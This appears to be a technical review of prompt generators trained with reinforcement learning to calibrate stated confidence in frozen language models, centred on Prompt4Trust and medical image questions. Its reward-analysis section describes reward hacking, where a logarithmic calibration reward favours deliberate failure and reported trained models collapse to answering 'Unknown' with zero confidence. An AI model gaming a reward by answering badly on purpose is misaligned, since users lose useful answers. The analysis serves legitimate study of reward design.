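# Trained prompt generators for calibrated confidence in frozen language models

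## Stated confidence and the attempt to improve it through the prompt

A user can ask a large language model to give, with each answer, the probability that the answer is right. This number is the model's stated confidence (many papers say verbalized confidence), and it is usually too high. Most remedies either correct the number afterwards or train the model further to give a better one. A newer proposal leaves the model unchanged and adds to its prompt. In *Prompt4Trust*, Kriz, Janes and colleagues (2025) trained a second, small language model to write extra prompt text for each question, and rewarded it when the first model's stated confidence fitted the correctness of the answer. The small model is a prompt generator, its text is a guidance prompt, and the model that reads the guidance prompt and answers the question is the downstream model.

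### What the number is for

A trustworthy confidence figure helps a person or program decide what to do with a model's answer. A hospital or a law firm, for example, can act on the confident answers and have an expert check the rest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses: sending a hard question to a stronger model, declining to answer, or using more computation only where it is needed. In a chain of automated steps, the figure can determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops, and an overconfident mistake early in the chain carries into the later steps. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one of them gives low confidence to its errors, that model is much more useful, even though their accuracy is the same.

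Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured it in a preregistered study of eleven models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions, but this nine-point gap varied widely with difficulty. On easy tests of science knowledge and reading comprehension, most of the models were underconfident. On the hardest items of a test about human lifespans, the models stated 34.2% confidence where the true probability was 9.6%. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, which leaves it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

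Stated confidence seems to vary very little in many models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%. The figures clustered on a few high values for both wrong and right answers. Part of the cause is probably how developers train models after pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that instruction tuning and training on human preferences damage calibration even while accuracy improves. They also point to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a blind guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

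### Three measures on ten answers

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. A model can have either without the other, as the following invented set of ten answers illustrates.

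| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 70% | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Six answers of ten are right, so accuracy is 0.60. Average confidence is 0.80, and overconfidence is therefore 0.20.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If half the answers are in a 90% bin with a gap of 0.10 and half are in a 70% bin with a gap of 0.30, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. A perfect score is zero. ECE depends on the choice of bin edges, and not all papers compute it the same way.

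The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 70% contribute 0.09 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.49 each. The sum is 2.50, so the Brier score over the ten answers is 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one.

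AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are equal in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change it.

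### The constant forecast

Suppose the model writes 60% beside all ten answers instead of using two confidence levels. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. But the stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because every pair is tied and AUROC is 0.5. Wang and colleagues give this case as their reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE.

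The Brier score of a constant forecast has a simple form. If accuracy is a and the model always states a, a fraction a of the answers contributes (1 − a)² each and the remaining fraction 1 − a contributes a² each:

a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a)

At a = 0.60 this is 0.24. The original forecasts scored 0.25, so the constant forecast is better on the Brier score too. The third row below shows what the original forecasts would have scored with the same ordering but calibrated confidences, 80% instead of 90% and 40% instead of 70%.

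| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 90% or 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Constant: 60% throughout | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 80% or 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Murphy's standard decomposition of the Brier score explains these differences. The score equals a(1 − a), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit called resolution for bins whose accuracy differs from the overall accuracy a. For the forecasts as stated, that is 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.25. The constant forecast has no penalty and no credit, so it scores 0.24. A method that lowers ECE and the Brier score may have improved the model's confidence, or it may only have made it more uniform across questions. Comparing the Brier score with a(1 − a) helps to distinguish the two, because a score falls below a(1 − a) only if the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

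*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, includes a baseline of this kind. It compares each model's Brier score on 200 private four-option questions with that of a guesser who always states 25%, whose expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models tested did worse. The guesser is an odd baseline for a model that knows something, because a model with accuracy a that always states a has an expected score of a(1 − a), which rises as accuracy climbs from 25% to 50%. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser. It is fairer to compare each model with the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right on 82.7% of the questions, that score is about 0.143, and its actual score of 0.103 is well below it.

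Equal ECE can also conceal unequal information in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and a signal from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to separate statistically. Yet agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (These are pooled figures, and the questions behind them were not the same for each signal.)

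Researchers disagree about how much weight AUROC deserves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, makes it his primary metric because it directly measures whether a signal can be used to pick out the answers to hand over. I think each view is right for different users, and the report needs both AUROC and a measure of calibration.

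A clinic that sends the least certain fifth of its answers to a specialist only needs to rank the answers by confidence, but a patient who reads a single answer can judge its reliability only by the stated confidence.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Besides stating its confidence in writing, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and these probabilities can also be used to measure confidence. Companies that sell model access often withhold them, which is one reason to ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gave another reason by showing that, for models trained on human preferences, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities. The paper tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on three sets of factual questions.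 For GPT-4 on trivia questions, calibration error was 0.078 with the model's probabilities and 0.024 with stated confidence. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each reduced the error further in many cases. On science questions, ChatGPT's error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

The finding has limits, since Claude 1 did worse with stated confidence on the science questions (0.265 against 0.216) and the gains for Llama 2 were inconsistent. Because token probabilities were unavailable for the closed models, Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. They also describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, which would turn the 0.20 of the worked example into 0.05, so their figures are not comparable with ordinary ECEs. Their "AUC" measures accuracy as the least confident answers are discarded, so it also differs from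 AUROC. On that measure ChatGPT's stated confidence and its sampled probabilities were nearly level, at 0.744 and 0.752 on the science questions with one guess, so most of the improvement was in calibration.

Stated confidence looks worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A measure computed from their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. Ferdous found the same pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text and was already used as the downstream model in *Prompt4Trust*. Across 19 image conditions, from clean photographs to severe darkness, its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%. Under strong glare,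 AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. Each condition had only about 100 images, the glare condition had only about 13 errors, and the use of a single prompt template may partly explain why stated confidence varied so little. Still, the model's forecast was nearly constant, averaging 87% even in the darkest images, where accuracy fell to 22%.

### Leaving the weights alone

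The weights of a language model are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A model is frozen when its weights stay fixed while something around it changes. Customers who use a model through an API, a web interface that accepts and returns text, have to leave it frozen because they have no access to its weights. Freezing a model can also save storage. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, point out that adapting their largest model separately to each task means storing 11 billion weights per task, whereas one frozen copy can serve all tasks.

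What remains open to change is the input, and there are four main ways to change it:

- A fixed instruction is one hand-written text that goes unchanged with every question. Kriz and colleagues use "think step-by-step, do not be over-confident" as their example, and object that such a text takes no account of the question it accompanies. Later benchmarks test how far hand-written instructions go.
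- A searched prompt is also one text for all questions, but an algorithm finds it by scoring many candidates.
- Learned input vectors replace words altogether. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and prompt tuning places extra lists of this kind in front of the question and adjusts them directly. That requires gradients, calculations of how a small change in the input would alter the model's error, and these have to pass back through the model itself. An ordinary API does not offer that.
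- A prompt generator writes a new text for each question. It needs only the downstream model's outputs, at the price of a training run with many calls to that model and one extra generation per question afterwards.

### From accuracy to calibration

For several years researchers used learned prompts to get more answers right. Lester and colleagues trained input vectors for T5, a family of Google models, on a set of language-understanding tasks. On the largest T5 model, the method matched full retraining with over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. The vectors had no readable meaning and worked only with the model they were trained for.

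*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) returned to prompts made of actual text and did not need gradients from the downstream model. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that earned more. A small trainable layer inside a compact language model chose the prompt tokens, and the reward came from the downstream model's output. With 16 examples per class, five-token prompts beat hand-written ones on every classification dataset in the main comparison, though many of the winning prompts were gibberish. For classification, Deng and colleagues discarded the trained layer and kept the text, so the product was a searched prompt. They also encountered a reward problem that bears on calibration. If the reward is simply the probability of the correct label, the search may find a prompt that makes one label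 very probable for any input. They added a large bonus for classifying each example correctly, to reduce the advantage of such prompts.

*Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a per-question generator, a T5 model of at most 750 million parameters. The downstream models included ChatGPT, which was accessible only through an API. For news summaries, the generator read the article and wrote keywords that the summary should mention. It learned first from example keywords and then through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Training on 4,000 articles raised overlap scores by 4 to 13%. On a dialogue task, training on 80 dialogues improved ChatGPT's combined score by up to 41.4%. PRewrite (Kong and colleagues, 2024) applies reinforcement learning to rewriting prompts.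 Kriz and colleagues group it with RLPrompt as work that mainly measured success by accuracy.

*Prompt4Trust* kept Li and colleagues' general arrangement of a small trained generator in front of a frozen model, but changed the reward to depend on both the correctness of the answer and the confidence stated with it. *Prompt4Trust* describes its method as the first use of reinforcement learning on prompts to calibrate models that handle images as well as text, and reports lower calibration error on medical image questions. Choosing a reward is harder for this target than for accuracy. ECE alone would not work, because a generator could bring it to zero by steering the downstream model to state the same confidence on every question.

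## Theory: how the generator is trained and what its reward favours

ECE is calculated over a whole set of answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each guidance prompt the generator writes. Kriz and colleagues therefore score every answer separately, using the logarithm of the stated confidence and an extra penalty for being wrong. The behaviour that earns the most under this formula can be worked out by hand, and the result differs in one respect from what the paper claims.

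### The training loop

Each training question has a correct answer on file. One pass through the loop has six steps:

1. The generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the question, the answer options and an instruction. It does not receive the image.
2. It writes a guidance prompt of at most 256 tokens.
3. A program appends the guidance prompt to the question, the options and the task instruction, and sends this text to the downstream model together with the image.
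4. The downstream model returns an answer and a confidence out of 100. Dividing by 100 gives p.
5. The program checks the answer against the correct one and computes a reward from the result and p.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that guidance prompts with higher rewards become more likely.

The downstream model stays frozen throughout. After training, the system runs the first four steps and no longer needs the correct answer.

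The generator never receives the image, so it can respond only to signs of difficulty in the text, such as a rare diagnosis or options that differ in a small detail. It gets the same input for two identically worded questions, even if one is about a sharp scan and the other about a blurred one, so any difference in confidence has to come from the downstream model.

### The reward

With natural logarithms, the reward is:

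- log p if the answer is right
- log(1 − p) − 1 if the answer is wrong
- log(10⁻¹²), about −27.6, if the program cannot read both an answer and a confidence from the output

A stated confidence of 100% on a wrong answer would require the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. To avoid this, the program replaces any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ with that value before taking the logarithm.

| Stated confidence p | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
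|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| 0.60 | −0.51 | −1.92 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −4.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | −24.03 |

The highest reward is zero, for a right answer at full confidence. Unreadable output scores below a wrong answer at 100%, so the generator always scores higher when the downstream model follows the required format. The table also shows how steeply the logarithm penalises wrong answers near certainty. Raising confidence from 95% to 100% adds 0.05 to the reward for a right answer but subtracts 20 for a wrong one. The additional −1 contributes little to these penalties, and its effect is clearest at 50%, where the logarithm alone would reward right and wrong answers equally.

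### One group of eight guidance prompts

*Prompt4Trust* trains its generator with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. The generator writes eight guidance prompts, the downstream model answers once with each, and each reward is compared with the average of the eight. This comparison helps because a single reward, such as −1.9, is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the question was. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network to predict the reward, and GRPO avoids that extra computation.

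The advantage of a guidance prompt is its reward minus the group's average reward. In the invented group below, four prompts led to right answers and four to wrong ones, and the average reward is −1.61.

| Number of prompts | Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 0.95 | −0.05 | +1.56 |
| 1 | right | 0.60 | −0.51 | +1.10 |
| 1 | right | 0.50 | −0.69 | +0.92 |
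| 1 | wrong | 0.50 | −1.69 | −0.08 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.60 | −1.92 | −0.30 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.95 | −4.00 | −2.38 |

GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the guidance prompts with positive advantages and lowers it for the others, in proportion to the advantage. The strongest push in this group is away from the two prompts that led to wrong answers with 95% confidence. Kriz and colleagues make four updates from each batch. After the first update, the generator differs slightly from the model that wrote the prompts, so GRPO corrects for this using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It limits this ratio so that no single batch changes the generator too much. A penalty also discourages drift from the original model.

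The usual form of GRPO, as Wang and colleagues describe it, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group whose rewards differ by hundredths can change the generator as much as one whose rewards differ by whole points. Kriz and colleagues leave this division out, so the groups with the largest reward differences influence training most. Under this reward, those are the groups that contain a wrong answer given with 100% confidence or an unreadable answer.

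Such an answer can also distort its own group. Suppose one of the two wrong answers at 95% had been at 100% instead. The group average would fall to −4.12, and the remaining wrong answer at 95% would have an advantage of +0.12. GRPO would then slightly raise the probability of a prompt that led to an overconfident error, because another prompt did far worse. Dividing by the standard deviation would not help, since it changes an advantage's size but not its sign. The distortion should average out over thousands of groups, but it adds noise to a signal that already depends on one answer per guidance prompt.

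### The best confidence equals the accuracy

Within a single group, the reward favours high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. Nobody knows in advance which answers will be right, though, so what matters is the average over many similar questions. Suppose the downstream model is right on a fraction a of them and always states p. Its expected reward is:

E(p) = a log p + (1 − a)[log(1 − p) − 1]

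= a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p) − (1 − a)

The slope with respect to p is:

a/p − (1 − a)/(1 − p) = (a − p) / [p(1 − p)]

This is positive when p is below a and negative when p is above it, so the expected reward peaks at p = a. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore earns the highest expected reward by stating 60% confidence. The reward is a proper scoring rule with an extra term, −(1 − a), that does not contain p. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the same property of the logarithm to train the answering model itself.

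The extra −1 does not change the optimal confidence. It is the same for every wrong answer, whatever confidence goes with it, so replacing it with −5 or zero would leave the peak at p = a. Kriz and colleagues say that the asymmetry it creates encourages caution and sets their method apart from ordinary calibration, and they accept that some right answers will have lower confidence as a result. The derivation doesn't support this. If the trained system states less confidence than its accuracy warrants, the reason is not that the −1 makes a lower confidence optimal.

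Because the reward is logarithmic, equal errors in stated confidence can reduce it by different amounts. When accuracy is 80%, stating 95% lowers the expected reward by 0.14 compared with stating 80%, whereas stating 65% lowers it by only 0.05. A generator that cannot control the confidence precisely may therefore do better to aim slightly low. But when accuracy is 20%, stating 5% lowers the expected reward more than stating 35%. The reward therefore pushes confidence away from both 0% and 100%, which means it favours understating confidence only when the model is usually right.

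A reward can favour caution at every accuracy and still peak at p = a, so a developer who wants conservative confidence has better options than the −1. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies several rewards of this kind. One gives p for a right answer and p + log(1 − p) for a wrong one. At 50% accuracy, stating 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055 from its peak and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032, whereas the logarithmic reward falls equally for both. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards ranging from ones that favour overconfidence to ones that favour underconfidence, and the models' average bias mostly followed that order. The exception was one model on one mathematics dataset, where many answers had an invalid format.

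### How much a uniform reduction earns

The reward also rises substantially when guidance prompts correct only the model's average confidence, a cruder improvement than matching confidence to accuracy question by question. For example, a downstream model that is right on 80% of one half of the questions and 40% of the other half, but states 90% confidence on all of them, has an expected reward of −1.38. Lowering its confidence to 60% everywhere, which is its average accuracy, raises the expected reward to −1.07. Stating 80% on the easier half and 40% on the harder half raises it to −0.99.

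In this example, the uniform reduction raises the reward by 0.31 and telling the two halves apart adds another 0.09, so a constant forecast achieves more than three quarters of the available improvement. Unlike ECE, the reward favours the forecast that separates the questions, but a generator can get most of the gain by learning to write something like "state about 60%" for every question. Measurement is needed to tell whether it has learned more than that.

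### What the extra penalty does to accuracy

A guidance prompt can change which answer the downstream model gives, and with it the accuracy a. Suppose the stated confidence always matches the accuracy. Setting p = a in the expected reward gives the best reward available at each level of accuracy:

V(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) − (1 − a)

The slope of V is log[a/(1 − a)] + 1, which is zero where a/(1 − a) = 1/e, so a = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. V is lowest there, at −1.31. A small rise in accuracy therefore increases the reward if accuracy is above 27% and reduces it if accuracy is below 27%.

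The reason is that the original formula scores a wrong answer higher than a right one when stated confidence is below 27%. At 20%, for example, a right answer earns −1.61 and a wrong one −1.22. The logarithmic term is higher when low confidence turns out to be justified, and the penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is too small to offset the difference.

The reward can also favour complete failure, which is more troubling. A model that is certain to be wrong and states 0% earns log 1 − 1 = −1 every time. Tan and colleagues calculate that a calibrated answer beats this only when accuracy is above about 65%. Between 27% and 65%, small improvements in accuracy still raise the expected reward, but deliberate failure would earn more than the best honest attempt. The table compares V with the logarithm alone and with a reward based on the Brier score, which the next part explains.

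| Accuracy a, with p = a | Logarithm alone | *Prompt4Trust* reward | Correctness plus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.33 | −1.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.27 | −0.58 | −1.31 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | −0.67 | −1.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | −0.65 | −1.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the logarithm alone, certain failure and certain success have the same value. The −1 rewards accuracy by making success worth more, but it does so incompletely. For a general penalty B in place of 1, the reward is lowest at an accuracy of 1/(1 + e^B), so a larger penalty shrinks the range in which higher accuracy reduces the reward. A penalty of 5.3 would move the lowest point to about 0.5% and the break-even with certain failure to about 1.3%. B would have to be about 23 to remove the problem over the whole range that the clipping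 allows.

On multiple-choice questions, a model can be sure of answering wrongly only if it can rule out an option, but the reward can favour a less likely answer even without that certainty. Suppose the four options have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being right. Choosing the most likely option and stating 40% confidence earns −1.27 on average, while choosing the least likely and stating 10% earns −1.23, which is slightly better. This follows from the formula, but Kriz and colleagues did not observe it. In their main experiment, accuracy went up.

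This strategy would also be hard for a prompt generator to learn. The generator cannot see the image or pick the wrong option itself, so it would have to write text that leads the downstream model to give a poor answer with low confidence. If the text led the model to refuse, the output might not contain a readable answer, which would score −27.6. These obstacles reduce the risk but do not change what the reward favours.

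### Logarithmic and Brier rewards

The alternative in the last column of the table comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They give one point for a right answer and then subtract the answer's Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −p². The expected reward is:

a − a(1 − p)² − (1 − a)p² = 2ap − p²

This also peaks at p = a, where its value is a². That value rises with accuracy all the way from zero to one, so a model never gains by answering worse. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can have both properties if the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough unless the score is clipped. The correctness reward can also be too small for the Brier score. If the squared difference counts double, deliberate failure again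 gets a higher reward than a calibrated answer whenever accuracy is below 50%.

One of the rewards Tan and colleagues tested gives 1 + log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one. This is the *Prompt4Trust* reward for readable answers plus a constant 1, which has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group average. They used it to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied texts. In one version of the text questions, HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two of the sources at random, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy after training.

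| Reward | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Logarithm alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithm plus 1 for correctness | 0.0% | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier plus 1 for correctness | 51.1% | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

With the logarithm and a correctness reward of 1, the model stopped solving DeepMath problems altogether. On HotpotQA-Modified, it lost about two thirds of its accuracy on the easy questions and nine tenths on the hard ones. Some of its final answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On ordinary HotpotQA, where training for correctness alone had reached 66%, just above the break-even, it lost only one point. However, the break-even does not reliably predict the collapse, since accuracy on the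 hard BigMath problems was far below it and fell by only five points. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the collapse occurs. They found no sign of it when they reduced the weight of the logarithm to about 0.19, which is equivalent to raising the penalty in the *Prompt4Trust* reward from 1 to 5.3.

These experiments, like those of Damani and colleagues, trained the answering model itself. Training can change that model's weights so that it writes "Unknown", whereas a prompt generator has to produce the same behaviour in a frozen model through the prompt. The results are therefore indirect evidence about *Prompt4Trust*. They do show that the formula's incentive can be strong enough to change a trained model's behaviour, and that a Brier reward with the same correctness bonus avoids the damage.

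Another practical advantage of the Brier reward is that its worst value is −1. A wrong answer at 100% scores only 0.10 lower than one at 95%, so a single extreme answer cannot dominate a group. The disadvantage is a weak signal close to certainty. If a model is right 95% of the time but states 100%, the overstatement lowers its expected reward by 0.0025 under the Brier reward and by about 0.95 under the clipped logarithm. The logarithm's heavy penalty for false certainty has some merit in medical use, where people may act on the most confident answers without checking them. Kriz and colleagues report results for only one reward, so it isn't known whether a generator trained with a Brier reward would do better or worse.

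### When the stated confidence does not move

All this assumes that guidance prompts can change the stated confidence. If the downstream model outputs 95% confidence with every guidance prompt, each right answer gets a reward of −0.05 and each wrong one gets −4.00. In a group of eight with four right answers and four wrong ones, the average reward is −2.02, and the advantage is +1.97 for each right answer and −1.97 for each wrong one. GRPO can still learn which prompts lead to right answers, but it receives no information about confidence. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero.

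This is an extreme case of an exploration problem in reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only behaviour that occurs at least occasionally during training. Wang and colleagues, who found that models rarely state a confidence below 50%, examined how this affects training. They used the Brier reward of Damani and colleagues to train Qwen3-8B, which was again the answering model itself. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few different confidence values per question. It had shifted its usual numbers downwards without learning to tell hard problems from easy ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

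Their explanation is mathematical. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, chooses value i with probability πᵢ, and earns an expected reward uᵢ when it does. If J is its average reward over all values, the training signal for value i is:

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

If the model almost never chooses a confidence value, the signal for that value is close to zero, however good the value would be. Suppose accuracy on a question type is 60% and the model states a confidence of either 95% or 60%. If it states 60% half the time, the signal in favour of 60% under a Brier reward is 0.031. If it states 60% once in a hundred times, the signal is 0.0012, about 25 times weaker. Larger groups help only a little. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a confidence near the right value, eight independent attempts have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one.

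The same algebra applies to a generator whose choices are guidance prompts instead of confidence values. Early in training, the generator has to write some prompts that lower the downstream model's confidence before it can learn that they are useful. An off-the-shelf language model asked for helpful text about a medical question may mostly write advice on how to answer it. If the eight prompts in a group differ only in wording, the downstream model's confidence may hardly vary among them.

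Training the answering model can make a confidence value it rarely states become common, even if this takes a long time. A frozen model's response to a given prompt never changes, so the generator can reach only the confidence values that some prompt elicits. Wang and colleagues show that, under this restriction, the expected Brier score is at least a(1 − a) plus the squared distance from a to the nearest value the model will state, where a is the model's accuracy. If a frozen model never states a confidence below 85% and is right 40% of the time, its expected Brier score is at least 0.24 + 0.45², or about 0.44, regardless of the generator's reward or how long it trains. But a model that follows instructions readily may need only one added sentence to go from 95% to 60%, so a generator that finds such a sentence can make a large change quickly.

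Wang and colleagues' remedy for answering models is to train them on examples covering the whole range of confidence values before starting reinforcement learning. With the Brier reward, this reduced average ECE on mathematics tests from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. A comparable first stage for a generator would teach it to write guidance prompts expressing different degrees of doubt. Li and colleagues similarly trained their keyword generator on examples before using rewards. Kriz and colleagues describe no such stage and start from an off-the-shelf model. Their downstream model must have responded to some of the prompts, since its average confidence on wrong answers was 57% with the trained generator and 96% without it.

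Before training a generator for another downstream model, a developer could measure how much the model's stated confidence varies between guidance prompts for the same question. Sampling several prompts for each of a few hundred questions would be enough. If the confidence hardly varies, training will first have to find prompts that change it at all.

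## Experiment: a trained generator on medical image questions

Kriz and colleagues tested their generator on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. It cut calibration error by more than two thirds compared with simply asking the downstream model for its confidence. Assigning 50% confidence to every answer would have produced an even lower error. The main evidence for the generator is therefore that the answers with the highest confidence were right much more often than the rest.

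### Data and methods

The questions come from PMC-VQA, a dataset that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built from figures in medical papers. It has 227,000 questions about 149,000 images, and the multiple-choice version gives four options per question. About 80% of the images are X-rays, CT scans and other radiological images, and the rest include pathology slides and microscope images. Zhang and colleagues checked the 2,000 test questions by hand.

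Kriz and colleagues trained the generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 5,000 questions drawn at random from the training set. They used another 1,000 to choose the sampling settings and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The downstream model was Qwen2-VL-2B. Kriz and colleagues presented the work in October 2025 at a workshop of ICCV, a computer vision conference. They compared five ways of getting a confidence:

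- The plain request asks the downstream model for an answer and a confidence.
- The fixed instruction adds the words "think step-by-step, do not be over-confident" to every question.
- Agreement samples 21 step-by-step responses per question and takes as confidence the share that match the original answer.
- Weighted agreement uses the same 21 responses but weights each by its stated confidence.
- The trained generator adds a guidance prompt written for the question.

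After training, the generator needs one short text and one answer per question, which takes much less compute than the 21 responses used by agreement. But a single pass through the 5,000 training questions, with eight guidance prompts each, takes 40,000 answers from the downstream model. Agreement uses that many responses on about 1,900 questions, so the generator reduces total compute only when it is used on more questions than that.

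### The example guidance prompt

Kriz and colleagues print a shortened version of one guidance prompt, for a question about what pattern the atrophy (loss of tissue) in a brain image suggests. The options are stroke, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease. The prompt is an instruction to the downstream model to look for unusual features that could point to a particular neurological condition, and to consider the clinical implications and diagnostic criteria for each option. The model wrongly chose multiple sclerosis with 90% confidence before it was given this prompt, and correctly chose Alzheimer's disease with 80% confidence when it was.

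The printed text doesn't mention confidence, and neither does the generator's instruction, which asks for a prompt to guide another model "in reasoning and selecting the correct answer". Only the reward connects the generator's writing to confidence. It is unclear how ordinary diagnostic advice would lower the confidence. The omitted part of the prompt may have been more direct, or the downstream model may become less sure when it has more to consider. Publishing a few hundred guidance prompts, with the confidence that followed each, would help to settle this.

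The two replies also give reason to doubt that the model's confidence depends on its reasoning. Each gives the answer and the confidence before the explanation, and a language model writes in order, so the explanation cannot have influenced the number. In the first reply, the model writes that the atrophy is not typical of multiple sclerosis, but then repeats that multiple sclerosis is the answer.

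### Results on the test questions

The table adds two columns to the published results: accuracy among readable answers, and the Brier score each method would have had if it had always stated that accuracy as its confidence.

| Method | Readable answers | Accuracy, all 2,000 | Accuracy, readable | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1,803 | 40.40% | 44.8% | 0.517 | 0.523 | 0.247 |
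| Fixed instruction | 1,923 | 44.25% | 46.0% | 0.493 | 0.496 | 0.248 |
| Agreement | 1,866 | 36.60% | 39.2% | 0.265 | 0.323 | 0.238 |
| Weighted agreement | 1,866 | 36.60% | 39.2% | 0.265 | 0.322 | 0.238 |
| Trained generator | 1,971 | 45.95% | 46.6% | 0.163 | 0.264 | 0.249 |

The fixed instruction hardly changed the confidence, while using agreement among 21 sampled responses roughly halved the ECE of the plain request. The generator did better than both. Its ECE was 0.10 lower than that of agreement, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of the 2,000 test questions.

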